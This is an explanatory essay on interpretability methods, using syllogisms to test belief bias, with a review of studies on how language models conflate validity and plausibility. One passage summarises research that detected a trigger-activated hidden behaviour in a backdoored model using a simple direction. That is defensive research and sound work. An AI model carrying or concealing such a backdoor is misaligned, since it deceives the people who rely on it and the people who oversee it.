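A few syllogisms can illustrate every method. Suppose a model must judge whether this argument is valid: all mammals are walkers, all whales are mammals, therefore all whales are walkers. The argument is valid but its conclusion is false, so logic and belief conflict. Reversing the first premise to "all walkers are mammals" makes the argument invalid without changing its conclusion. If whales are replaced with dogs, the conclusion becomes believable but the argument's logical form stays the same.

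| First premise | Conclusion about dogs (believable) | Conclusion about whales (unbelievable) |
|---|---|---|
| All mammals are walkers (valid) | Logic and belief both favour accepting | Conflict |
| All walkers are mammals (invalid) | Conflict | Logic and belief both favour rejecting |

A real experiment would use hundreds of such sets with different nouns. The experimenter can measure the model's answer with logits, the scores a network gives possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. The logit for "valid" minus the logit for "invalid" is positive when the model scores "valid" higher and zero when it scores the two equally. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this logit difference more than any other single measure, partly because each component adds to it roughly linearly. All the numbers below for the whale-and-dog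 model are invented.

### Probes: is the information there?

A linear probe for validity is a simple classifier. The experimenter runs the model on the syllogisms, records the residual stream at one layer and position (say, the last token before the answer), and labels each recorded vector *h* as coming from a valid or an invalid argument. The experimenter then finds weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

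p(valid) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

is close to 1 for the valid arguments and close to 0 for the others. Accuracy on new syllogisms shows how well the probe works, and repeating the procedure at every layer shows where validity becomes readable.

A probe's high accuracy means that a weighted sum of the activations can pick out the property, not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, points out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing, which later layers never access. So if a probe detects validity 95% of the time in a model that answers by believability, we can't conclude that the model has worked out the right answer and then overridden it.

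The probe may also have learned something other than validity. In the table above, the valid arguments are exactly those that begin "all mammals", so a probe could succeed by detecting word order. If the experiment used only the conflict problems, every valid argument would have an unbelievable conclusion, and the probe could succeed by detecting whether the conclusion is believable. Using many forms of syllogism and all four combinations of validity and believability rules out both shortcuts.

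A powerful enough probe can even learn a task largely by itself. To measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

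| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points but greatly increased the probe's capacity to memorise. Accuracy on the real task alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the linear probe. A similar control for the syllogisms would assign a random label to each trio of nouns, such as mammals, walkers and whales.

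Researchers now tailor controls to the shortcut they worry a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether a hidden state from a chain of thought would work when copied into another run. Early states work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Controls can also mislead. A probing method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74% on random labels, which would have made it the least selective method compared, although other evidence suggested the opposite. This result casts doubt on the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely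 from the probe.

### Directions: averaging and steering

A simpler way to find a direction for validity is to subtract one average from another:

*v* = mean(*h* for valid arguments) − mean(*h* for invalid arguments).

This difference-in-means direction requires no training. The experimenter can use it to read activations, by computing *v*·*h* for a new argument, or to change them. The choice of examples determines what the direction captures. Suppose activations had only two coordinates. The first is +1 for valid and −1 for invalid arguments, and the second is +1 for believable and −1 for unbelievable conclusions. If the examples include all four types of problem in equal numbers, *v* = (2, 0), which measures only validity. If they include only the conflict problems, the valid and invalid averages are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so *v* = (2, −2), which measures unbelievability as much as validity.

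Balanced examples remove only the confounds the experimenter has thought of. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The researchers built a direction from "yes" and "no" answers to questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?", and it detected the triggered behaviour almost perfectly. They argued that the triggered activations differed so much from the rest that many directions would have separated them. A direction can therefore detect a behaviour well without representing the concept it is named after.

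To steer the model towards "valid", the experimenter adds *v* to its activations:

*h* → *h* + *αv*,

where *α* sets the strength. If adding *v* raises the logit difference by 2 and subtracting it lowers the difference by 2, while random vectors of the same length do little, then later layers respond to *v*. A change along *v* is enough to change the answer. The model may still reach its answers by some other route when no one is steering it.

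The most common error is to mistake a shift in answers for a change in reasoning. Steering towards "valid" might correct a mistake by moving the valid whale argument from −0.5 to +1.5, but it might also make a mistake worse by moving the invalid dog argument from +0.5 to +2.5. In that case, *v* may represent only a tendency to output the word "valid". One check is to ask, "Is this argument invalid?" If *v* represents validity, steering along it should now push the model towards "no". Very large values of *α* can also produce activations unlike any the model normally has, so its behaviour then reveals little about how it normally works.

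Probabilities can make the effect of steering look more abrupt than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A plot of probability against *α* may therefore show a threshold even where the underlying change is smooth. Plotting the logit difference is a better way to test for a switch between two modes.

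### Ablation: what fails without it?

To ablate a component, such as an attention head, the experimenter replaces its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. The average is slightly better, because zero has no special meaning for the rest of the network. To ablate a direction, the experimenter removes the part of each activation that lies along it:

*h* → *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*, where *u* is *v* scaled to length 1.

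If the model judges validity much less accurately after the ablation, and random ablations of the same size do little harm, its judgments depended on something the ablation disturbed. This result does not by itself show that the model needed the information the probe found.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that removing a probe's direction from a network's activations may not remove the information the probe was reading. Jiang trained small networks on three tasks: tracking whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones, combining permutations, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After removing the probe's direction, he trained a new probe on the remaining activations, and it was as accurate as the old one in every network he checked. For example, a network can store the same answer twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*). Deleting the first coordinate disables a probe that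 relied on it, but a new probe can read *y* from the second. If later layers relied on the first coordinate, the network's performance collapses even though the information is still there. If they relied on the second, performance doesn't change, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the network never used *y*.

A better test is to keep finding and removing directions until no linear probe does better than chance, then run the network without any of them. Elazar and colleagues introduced this method as amnesic probing in 2021. On the bit and permutation tasks, removing one direction reduced the above-chance accuracy of Jiang's networks by less than 5%. Removing the whole set reduced it by 78–98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, whereas removing equally many random directions reduced it by at most 4%. The results varied widely between training runs, and the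 networks were small. In larger pretrained models, Jiang usually reached his limit of 256 directions before probes fell to chance. Even when probes do fall to chance, the information may survive in a form that no linear probe can read.

Jiang also found that, in the pretrained models, the layer where a probe worked best was never the layer where ablating its direction did the most damage. For example, in the 12-layer Pythia-160M, the probe read bracket depth best at layer 11, but ablation did the most damage at layer 7. So the layer where a probe is most accurate is a poor guide to where the model uses the information.

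Other components can also hide the effect of an ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads", which normally contribute little but take over when another head fails. In one study, this compensation replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so the measured effect of the ablation was less than a third of the component's original contribution.

### Activation patching: where does the difference arise?

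Ablation damages everything that a component contributes. Activation patching is more precise because it changes only what differs between two prompts. Take the valid whale argument as the clean prompt and the invalid one, with its first premise reversed, as the corrupted prompt. The procedure has three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the answer.
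3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.

The effect of the patch is the share of the clean run's score that it recovers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, calculate it from the logit differences *D* in the three runs:

share recovered = (*D* patched − *D* corrupted)/(*D* clean − *D* corrupted).

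| Run | Logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | +1.5 | 100% |
| Corrupted prompt | −2.5 | 0% |
| Corrupted prompt with head A's clean output | +0.5 | 75% |
| Corrupted prompt with head B's clean output | −2.1 | 10% |

For head A, this is (0.5 + 2.5)/(1.5 + 2.5) = 0.75. Its output evidently carries information about the order of the first premise, which is enough to change the answer. But head A may only pass on a result computed in earlier layers, because all its inputs in the clean run came from clean layers. The experiment also can't find components that process only the second premise, "all whales are mammals", because that premise is the same in both prompts.

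A patch can also score high by damaging the model. If a patch broke the model and left it undecided, the logit difference would be 0 and the share recovered would be 2.5/4, or 62.5%. Researchers can detect this by checking the two logits separately, since a real recovery should raise the logit for "valid", not just lower the one for "invalid".

Patching also works in the other direction, by copying a corrupted activation into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the reverse tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Suppose a third component produces the right answer from the outputs of A and B:

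| What the third component requires | Clean A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect | Breaks the answer |
| Either A or B | Restores the answer | No effect |

A null result can therefore be misleading. In the top row, A carries half of what the model needs, yet patching in its clean output changes nothing. This contradicts the explanation in *PatchLens* (2026), a tool that introduces patching to non-experts, that an unchanged output means the relevant information was somewhere else. The bottom row matters for dual-process questions. When a conclusion is both valid and believable, a logical process and a belief-based one would each be enough to produce the right answer, so disrupting either might have no effect. Conflict problems avoid this because the two processes would favor different answers.

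The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Some researchers add random noise to the key words instead of using a second, meaningful prompt. When Zhang and Nanda located factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as those from swapping in a similar word. In another task, the two methods picked out different attention heads. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words, because noise may break the model's normal mechanisms. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) suggests auditing steps such as confirming that the corrupted prompt is of a kind the model normally handles, and repeating the analysis with other metrics, corruptions, seeds and prompts.

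### Testing a whole circuit

Patching one component at a time identifies the components involved. To learn how they are connected, researchers can patch a single path, so that a change in one component reaches only one other. Some automatic methods test every connection and discard those with little effect. Others estimate all the effects at once from the network's gradients, which is much faster but less exact.

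One well-understood circuit continues repeated sequences. After "A B C A B", a small transformer can predict "C" using two attention heads. One head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "C" also holds information about the "B" before it. At the second "B", the other head uses that information to attend to "C" and raises its probability. In larger models, the same behaviour involves more components.

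A candidate circuit for logical validity should pass two tests. If it is necessary, removing it should ruin performance. If it is sufficient, performance should survive when the experimenter replaces the activations of everything else with those from corrupted prompts. Barez and colleagues score both by dividing the altered model's performance by the intact model's. With raw accuracy on two-choice questions, it makes sense to subtract the 50% that guessing would achieve:

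necessity = 1 − (accuracy without the circuit − 50%)/(intact accuracy − 50%)

sufficiency = (accuracy with only the circuit − 50%)/(intact accuracy − 50%).

Suppose a model judges 80% of the conflict problems correctly when intact, 53% without the circuit, and 71% with only the circuit. Subtracting the 50% expected from guessing leaves 30, 3, and 21 percentage points, so the circuit's necessity is 1 − 3/30 = 90% and its sufficiency is 21/30 = 70%. Without this correction, necessity would be 34% and sufficiency 89%.

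The circuit should also be specific. If removing it lowers scores by 27 points on syllogisms, 6 on arithmetic and 3 on factual questions, its specificity is 27/(27 + 6 + 3) = 75%. This figure depends on which other tasks the experimenter includes, and those tasks should be as hard as the syllogisms. Barez and colleagues report that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, and that few are small, necessary and sufficient at once.

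### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

A circuit can pass all these tests even if the researcher is wrong about what it computes. Causal abstraction, a theory that Atticus Geiger and colleagues develop in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), requires the researcher to state the hypothesis as an algorithm with intermediate variables and assign each variable to a part of the network. Swapping a part's activations between two inputs must then change the network's answer as the algorithm predicts.

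Suppose the hypothesis is that the model computes *L*, whether the conclusion follows, and *B*, whether the conclusion is believable, and that a switch, *S*, sets which one decides the answer. The base input is the valid whale argument, on which the model follows logic and answers "valid". The source input, which supplies the swapped values, is the invalid dog argument, on which the model follows belief.

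| Swapped from source to base | Answer that the algorithm predicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Valid |
| *L* | Invalid, because the argument no longer counts as logical |
| *B* | Still valid, because logic decides |
| *S* | Invalid, because belief now decides and the conclusion about whales is unbelievable |

The experimenter makes each of these swaps, called interchange interventions, in the network and compares its answer with the algorithm's. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of swaps after which the two agree. If 870 of 1,000 swaps agree, the accuracy is 87%. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of a language model called Alpaca, treats the score as a graded measure, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the realistic aim for large models as approximate abstraction. A part of the network that did nothing would pass every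 test of *B* in which the algorithm predicts no change, so accuracy on the swaps that should change the answer is worth reporting separately.

The network may spread a variable across thousands of neurons, each of which also helps represent other things. In that case the experimenter can swap only the component along a direction *u* of length 1:

*h* base → *h* base + ((*h* source − *h* base)·*u*)*u*.

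If a network represents a variable along several directions, experimenters can look for them with a method called distributed alignment search. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the method learns a rotation of the activation space, after which the variable should occupy a few coordinates. The experimenter swaps those coordinates and then reverses the rotation.

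A high score on new problems is strong evidence that the algorithm describes the network at Marr's algorithmic level, at least for inputs of that kind. The main danger is searching too freely for a mapping, since a sufficiently flexible one can fit an algorithm even to an untrained network. Makelov and colleagues (2024) also described a subtler illusion, in which swapping along a direction can activate a normally dormant pathway and change the output as if the intended variable had changed.

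### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

All the methods so far start with a property or comparison that the researcher has chosen, but a model may judge syllogisms using something no psychologist has thought of. Some tools are designed to find what a model represents without the researcher specifying what to look for. They include sparse autoencoders and, less commonly, Anthropic's Jacobian lens.

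Neurons are hard to interpret individually because most respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a much larger collection. It first computes how active each feature is, then rebuilds the vector from the active ones:

*z* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*), and then *ĥ* = *W*₂*z*.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If *h* has 4,096 numbers, *z* might have 32,768, nearly all of them zero. Training minimises

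‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*·(sum of the numbers in *z*),

so the autoencoder has to rebuild *h* accurately while keeping total feature activity low. Some newer versions simply keep the *k* most active features, with *k* typically between 32 and 150. To label a feature, a researcher or another model looks at the texts that activate it most. A feature that was active for false conclusions about animals, for example, might play a part in belief bias. Whether it does is a question for ablation and steering.

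Later layers may depend on the unexplained remainder, *h* − *ĥ*. According to Barez and colleagues, 10–50% of the features in a poorly tuned autoencoder almost never activate. A general feature can also have gaps. For example, a feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature activates instead. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of the features. Failing to find a feature for validity is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent validity. Barez and colleagues suggest that probes or distributed alignment search may be more reliable for concepts chosen in advance.

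An autoencoder rebuilds a single set of activations, so it can't show how the network turned one set into another. A transcoder is similar but learns to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input, using a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. *Circuit Tracing*, which Ameisen and colleagues published in 2025, uses these features to draw a graph of how a model handles one prompt:

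1. Train cross-layer transcoders to imitate all the feed-forward blocks.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and save its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on every other.
3. Build a replacement model that uses the transcoders and the saved attention patterns. At each layer, add an error term equal to whatever the transcoders got wrong.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
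5. Remove weak connections and group related features until a person can follow the graph.

With the attention patterns fixed, the contributions to a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a feature for "whales are walkers" receives a total input of 5.0, with 2.5 from a feature for the first premise, 1.5 from a feature for the second, and 1.0 from error terms. In the graph, the model would appear to combine the two premises, but a fifth of the input would be unexplained.

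The error terms guarantee that the replacement model matches the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. Without error terms or saved attention patterns, the replacement for an 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. Anthropic has released open-source tools for the method, and its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), says that the graphs "(partially)" show the steps a model took.

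Two of the gaps are particular problems for research on deliberation. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that information moved from a premise to the conclusion, but not why the model attended to that premise. Barez and colleagues also report that cross-layer transcoders imitate models better on factual recall and syntax than on complex reasoning and arithmetic. A researcher might therefore get a clear graph for an intuitive task and a confusing one for a deliberative task, and wrongly attribute the difference to the model rather than to the transcoder.

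A graph is best treated as a hypothesis to test in the original model. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) mentions two conditions that Hanna and Ameisen set for claims that a model plans a rhyme. The feature for the rhyming word must appear before the model writes the word, and changing the feature must affect that word. Likewise, a feature for an intermediate conclusion about whales should be active before the model answers, and suppressing it should change the answer. Interpreting the graphs still takes a lot of human work. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applied a version of the method to the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, human experts derived the final circuits from the graphs.

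### Which methods can distinguish two circuits from one graded process?

| Method | What a positive result supports | Main pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The property is readable from the activations | The model may not use it |
| Difference in means | The two groups differ along this direction | The groups may differ in something else |
| Steering | Changing the direction is enough to change the answer | The direction may only favour a certain word |
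| Ablation | The model relies on what the ablation disturbed | General damage, or information that survives elsewhere |
| Activation patching | The component carries a difference between two prompts that affects the answer | The result depends on the choice of prompts, metric and direction of copying |
| Circuit tests | The circuit is necessary or sufficient for the behaviour | Its function may still be unclear |
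| Interchange interventions | The network behaves like a particular algorithm | Too much freedom in matching the algorithm to the network |
| Sparse autoencoder | A few features approximately rebuild the activations | Unstable features and an unexplained remainder |
| Attribution graph | A possible route from prompt to answer | Fixed attention patterns and large error terms |

Probes and difference-in-means directions can't distinguish two circuits from one graded process. In the earlier comparison, the invented single-score and switch machines both respond to validity and believability, so these methods would detect both signals in either machine. Steering gives weak evidence because a sudden jump in the logit difference would suggest a switch, but a single process can also have a threshold. Patching is more useful if the experimenter compares which components matter on easy problems with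 which matter on hard ones.

Interchange interventions can distinguish the two machines if the experimenter examines each problem individually. For valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, the experimenter can swap in the belief signal from a problem with a believable conclusion. In the single-score machine, the log-odds of acceptance then rise by 3 on every problem. In the machine with a switch, they stay the same on the 42% of problems where the logical procedure has already taken over and rise by about 4.2 on the rest. The average acceptance rates after the swap, 96% and 98%, would hardly differ.

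Swapping the switch is an even better test. Copying it from a problem where the model followed logic into problems where it followed belief should make the model more likely to accept the valid whale argument and less likely to accept the invalid dog argument. Adding a fixed amount to a single score can only make the model more likely to accept both arguments or less likely to accept both. But one circuit with two modes could also pass this test. To rule that out, the experimenter would also need to ablate the logical and the belief-based components in turn.

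## Do language models separate logic from belief?

Three studies of syllogisms have each done part of this programme, on different models. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) found attention heads that complete syllogisms made of letters, and concluded that other heads bring in beliefs when real words replace the letters. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) found that larger models represent logic and belief along overlapping directions. The third study tried to steer models away from relying on belief.

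### A circuit for syllogisms made of letters

Kim and colleagues studied GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. Their prompts had the form "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and the correct continuation is "C". A model could easily produce "B" instead, because the prompt already contains "All A are B". They measured the difference between the logits for "C" and "B".

They looked for the heads responsible by activation patching, with two kinds of corrupted prompt. One replaced the second "B" with a new letter, so that the premises no longer connected. Patching clean activations into this prompt picked out a head in layer 11 that moves information from the second "B" to the position of "C". By multiplying out the head's weights, the researchers found that it lowers the score of whichever letter it attends to. It relies on four earlier heads that respond to repeated letters. The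 other kind of prompt changed all the letters, and revealed nine heads that affect which letters' information reaches the end of the prompt. Kim and colleagues put the parts together like this:

1. Some heads simply repeat the first premise, which favours "B".
2. Other heads detect that "B" has occurred twice.
3. The layer-11 head lowers the score of "B".
4. Later heads carry the result to the end of the prompt, where "C" overtakes "B".

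Default-interventionist theories predict roughly this pattern, in which later processing replaces an early answer. But the early answer here comes from repeated wording, not belief, so it is closer to the matching bias in Wason's selection task. It's also unclear whether the correction is logical inference. The rule "avoid the letter that occurred twice" gives the right answer to every prompt of this form. Given "All A are B. All C are B", the same rule would favour "C", although nothing follows about how A and C are related. Kim and colleagues tested 15 forms of syllogism, all valid, so their experiments can't distinguish a rule of inference from this shortcut.

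Within those limits, the circuit was both necessary and sufficient. Performance fell as the researchers removed its heads, and returned in full when they kept only those heads and fixed all the others at their average outputs. The result held when they replaced the letters with numbers or wrote "Each A is B". It also held for all four forms that GPT-2 Medium completed correctly at least 60% of the time, but not for most of the others. They found a similar suppression mechanism in other sizes of GPT-2, in two Pythia models and in Llama 3.2 1B, but the Qwen 2.5 models applied the suppression at a different position.

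### What changes with real words

The researchers then replaced the letters with words. In 90 prompts the premises are true, as in "men are humans, humans are mortal, so men are mortal." The other 90 contain false premises, as in "pilots are people, people are blond, so pilots are blond."

Removing the circuit hurt performance on both sets, so it was still necessary. Keeping only the circuit restored much of the performance on true premises but not on false ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this failure to additional attention heads that encode world knowledge and contaminate the circuit.

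Kim and colleagues supported this explanation by changing the subject of the syllogism ("men" or "pilots"), which is irrelevant to the choice between the other two terms. With letters, the change had no average effect. With real words, it reduced the logit difference by 0.66, about three times the baseline value. The effect varied a lot between prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.27. The particular words therefore matter, but this experiment doesn't locate the heads responsible, and they didn't identify those heads individually.

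The failure on false premises also does not fit their explanation well. If the other heads only pulled the model towards its beliefs, averaging them out should have improved its answers about the blond pilots. Instead, the circuit alone did worse than the whole model, which suggests that some heads outside it contribute to the right answer. Belief could also enter through the feed-forward blocks, which the experiment left running. False premises did not always make the task harder, either. Llama 3.2 1B was right on 81% of prompts with true premises and 70% with false ones, but Pythia-1B was right on 31% with true premises and 43% with false ones.

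### Measuring the content effect in larger models

Bertolazzi and colleagues asked models to judge syllogisms "valid" or "invalid" instead of completing them. Their 1,280 syllogisms combine all 64 possible pairs of premises with ten trios of nouns (labradors, dogs and canines, for example) and with either plausible or implausible conclusions. A plausible conclusion is one that is true in the real world. About 42% of the syllogisms are valid. They tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models answered either directly or after a chain of thought.

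These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-32B:

| Argument | Conclusion | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Plausible | 100% | 98.67% |
| Valid | Implausible | 60.92% | 93.10% |
| Invalid | Plausible | 67.50% | 86.67% |
| Invalid | Implausible | 98.04% | 100% |

The content-effect score averages two differences: how much a plausible conclusion helps on valid arguments, and how much an implausible one helps on invalid arguments. For direct answers this gives

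((100 − 60.92) + (98.04 − 67.50))/2 = (39.08 + 30.54)/2 = 34.8 points, or 0.348.

This score equals the average accuracy when logic and belief agree (99.0%) minus the average accuracy when they conflict (64.2%). A score of 1 would mean that plausibility alone decided the answer, and a score of 0 would mean that it had no influence.

All ten models showed a content effect in their direct answers, with scores from 0.063 to 0.418. Believability sways people most on invalid arguments, but it swayed nine of these models more on valid ones and the tenth about equally on both. The mechanism could still be the same, because a general reluctance to answer "valid" would be enough to reverse the human pattern. If the invented single-score machine started at −0.8 instead of 0.8, plausibility would shift its acceptance rate by 63 points on valid arguments and 39 on invalid ones.

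### Directions for validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for validity at the last token before the answer. They computed another for plausibility from a separate task in which the models labelled 1,056 conclusions "true" or "false".

They tested each direction by steering against the model's answer, adding the direction if the answer was negative and subtracting it if positive. The share of answers that flipped, which they call steering power, was near 0 in early layers and near 1 in some late ones. The two directions worked best at similar layers.

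They then compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For their two main models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the paper's text gives an average similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 in the layers where steering worked well, though a figure caption puts the lower bound at 0.53. Both ranges are far above the similarity between validity and two control concepts, harmlessness and being the broader of two categories, which stayed between −0.17 and 0.13. The second control used the same nouns as the syllogisms, so shared vocabulary can't explain the overlap. The directions overlap substantially but are not the same, since even a cosine of 0.64 corresponds to an angle of 50 degrees.

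The overlap also had causal consequences. Adding the plausibility direction changed verdicts about validity, and adding the validity direction changed verdicts about truth. In nine of the ten models, doing this in at least one layer could flip more than 75% of answers. In Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the Qwen models, the figure was about 50%.

Bertolazzi and colleagues interpret this as a conflation of two concepts, but the directions could instead represent approval of whatever the question is about. One would expect to find the answer itself at the last token before it, and "valid" and "true" both express approval. A shared approval direction would produce the overlap and the cross-steering without any confusion between logic and belief. The controls don't rule this out, since neither "harmless" nor "broader category" means that something is correct. Asking "Is this argument invalid?" would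 again be a useful check, since the relation between the directions should reverse only if they represent approval.

### Does the overlap predict the bias?

Models with more overlap tended to have larger content effects. Bertolazzi and colleagues combined ten models, two prompting styles and three wordings of each prompt. They dropped three of the 60 combinations because the models mostly answered directly when told to reason step by step. A regression on the other 57 gave

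content effect ≈ −0.260 + 0.557 × similarity + 0.188 (for direct answers only).

At a similarity of 0.6, the predicted content effect is 0.26 for direct answers and 0.07 after chain of thought. The coefficient for similarity is statistically significant (p = 0.017) but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.100 to 1.014. The 57 data points come from only ten models in three families.

More seriously, the method itself may produce some of this correlation. The researchers sorted the arguments by the model's verdicts rather than by their actual validity, because they wanted to capture the model's own representation. But a biased model labels arguments valid more often when their conclusions are plausible. If the four types of argument were equally common, 68% of those that Qwen2.5-32B judged valid in its direct answers would have plausible conclusions, compared with 33% of those it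 judged invalid. The "validity" direction would then include some plausibility even if the model represented the two separately. If the verdict and the plausibility of the conclusion were perpendicular coordinates, each worth +1 or −1, the method would give a validity direction of (2, 0.70), which has a cosine of 0.33 with plausibility. A larger content effect would produce a larger cosine, so the bias would be causing the measured overlap rather than resulting from it. Using equal numbers of plausible and implausible conclusions within each verdict would remove this artefact.

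It can't be the whole explanation, though. With the accuracies Qwen2.5-32B achieved after chain of thought, the same calculation gives a cosine of only 0.09, but the actual overlap did not shrink.

### Chain of thought reduces the bias but not the overlap

Chain-of-thought prompting reduced the content effect in every model except Qwen3-32B, which had little bias to begin with (0.063 before, 0.064 after). Qwen2.5-32B's score fell from 0.348 to 0.095, and scores after chain of thought ranged from −0.006 to 0.147. Yet the similarity between the two directions did not differ significantly between prompting styles (p = 0.625). This is the most puzzling result in the paper, because if overlapping directions caused the bias, we would expect them to overlap less when the bias nearly disappeared. Bertolazzi and colleagues leave this unexplained, and suggest studying how the two representations develop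 over the whole written text instead of only at its last token.

Part of the answer may be that cosine similarity ignores magnitude. Suppose a model answers "valid" when a score is above zero, and a valid argument contributes +1 while its implausible conclusion contributes −1.5. The total is −0.5, so the model wrongly answers "invalid". If written reasoning raises the contribution of validity to +6, the total becomes +4.5, and the model answers correctly even though belief still contributes −1.5. When the researchers plotted the activations of Qwen2.5-32B, many direct answers lay close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid", while chain of thought produced tighter clusters further from it. This fits the explanation, although a three-dimensional plot of thousands of dimensions is only suggestive. A better test would be to take the plausibility direction from direct answers and add it,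 at its original length, after a chain of thought. If the explanation is right, this should flip fewer answers than adding it does when the model answers directly.

An approval direction would also explain why the overlap persists. Writing out reasoning steps can change how a model reaches its verdict without changing how it represents that verdict just before answering. On this view, measurements at the last token cannot show whether logic and belief were separate earlier.

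Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from the training data. Most valid arguments people write down also have true premises, so a model sees few valid arguments for absurd conclusions. They have not tested this explanation.

### Steering away from belief

If validity and plausibility overlap, researchers might be able to separate them. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the activations over all the validity questions, subtracted the average over all the plausibility questions, and added 1.5 times the difference to the models' activations while they judged syllogisms. They searched for a layer where this reduced the content effect without much loss of accuracy.

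| Model | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.62% → 82.21% | 0.348 → 0.072 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.54% → 96.70% | 0.213 → 0.043 |

Steering cut the content effect in Qwen2.5-32B by about four-fifths but hardly changed overall accuracy. The content effect is accuracy on problems where logic and belief don't conflict minus accuracy on problems where they do. These results imply that accuracy rose from about 64% to 79% on conflict problems and fell from about 99% to 86% on the others. Steering therefore removed the help that belief had given as well as the harm, without making the model better at logic overall.

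The steered model may not even have become less sensitive to belief. Suppose it accepted every valid argument, 43% of the invalid ones with plausible conclusions, and 28% of the invalid ones with implausible conclusions. These invented rates reproduce both reported figures. Yet a model with these rates would just be accepting more arguments generally than the original model did, except for valid ones with plausible conclusions, where the rate was already at its maximum. We would need the acceptance rates for all four types of argument to know whether the vector separated logic from belief or only made the model more likely to answer "valid".

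The size of the improvement for Qwen3-14B is uncertain until someone checks the 96.70% figure. If it is correct, the result is much more impressive, since accuracy on conflict problems rose by about 19 points without falling on the rest. But the paper's main results give exactly the same accuracy for this model after chain of thought, while its appendix gives 98.47% for that condition. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error.

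In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) generated about 16,000 syllogisms from 24 schemes and tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes decoded both validity and plausibility most accurately about three-quarters of the way through the layers, so the researchers steered the models there. The steering vector was the average activation for correct answers minus the average for wrong ones.

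Adding the same vector to every problem reduced the measured content effect in six of the eight models but did not reduce it in Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen 2.5 3B. For those two, a classifier decided whether to add or subtract the vector for each argument. It compared the argument's activations with stored activations from arguments whose validity was known, and took a vote among the nearest ones.

| Model | Steering | Accuracy | Content effect (their measure) |
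|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Same for every problem | 58.2% → 73.6% | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Same for every problem | 85.0% → 83.3% | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Same for every problem | 88.9% → 89.9% | 5.4 → 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Set by classifier | 77.8% → 92.6% | 17.5 → 4.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Set by classifier | 85.3% → 85.3% | 7.1 → 5.2 |

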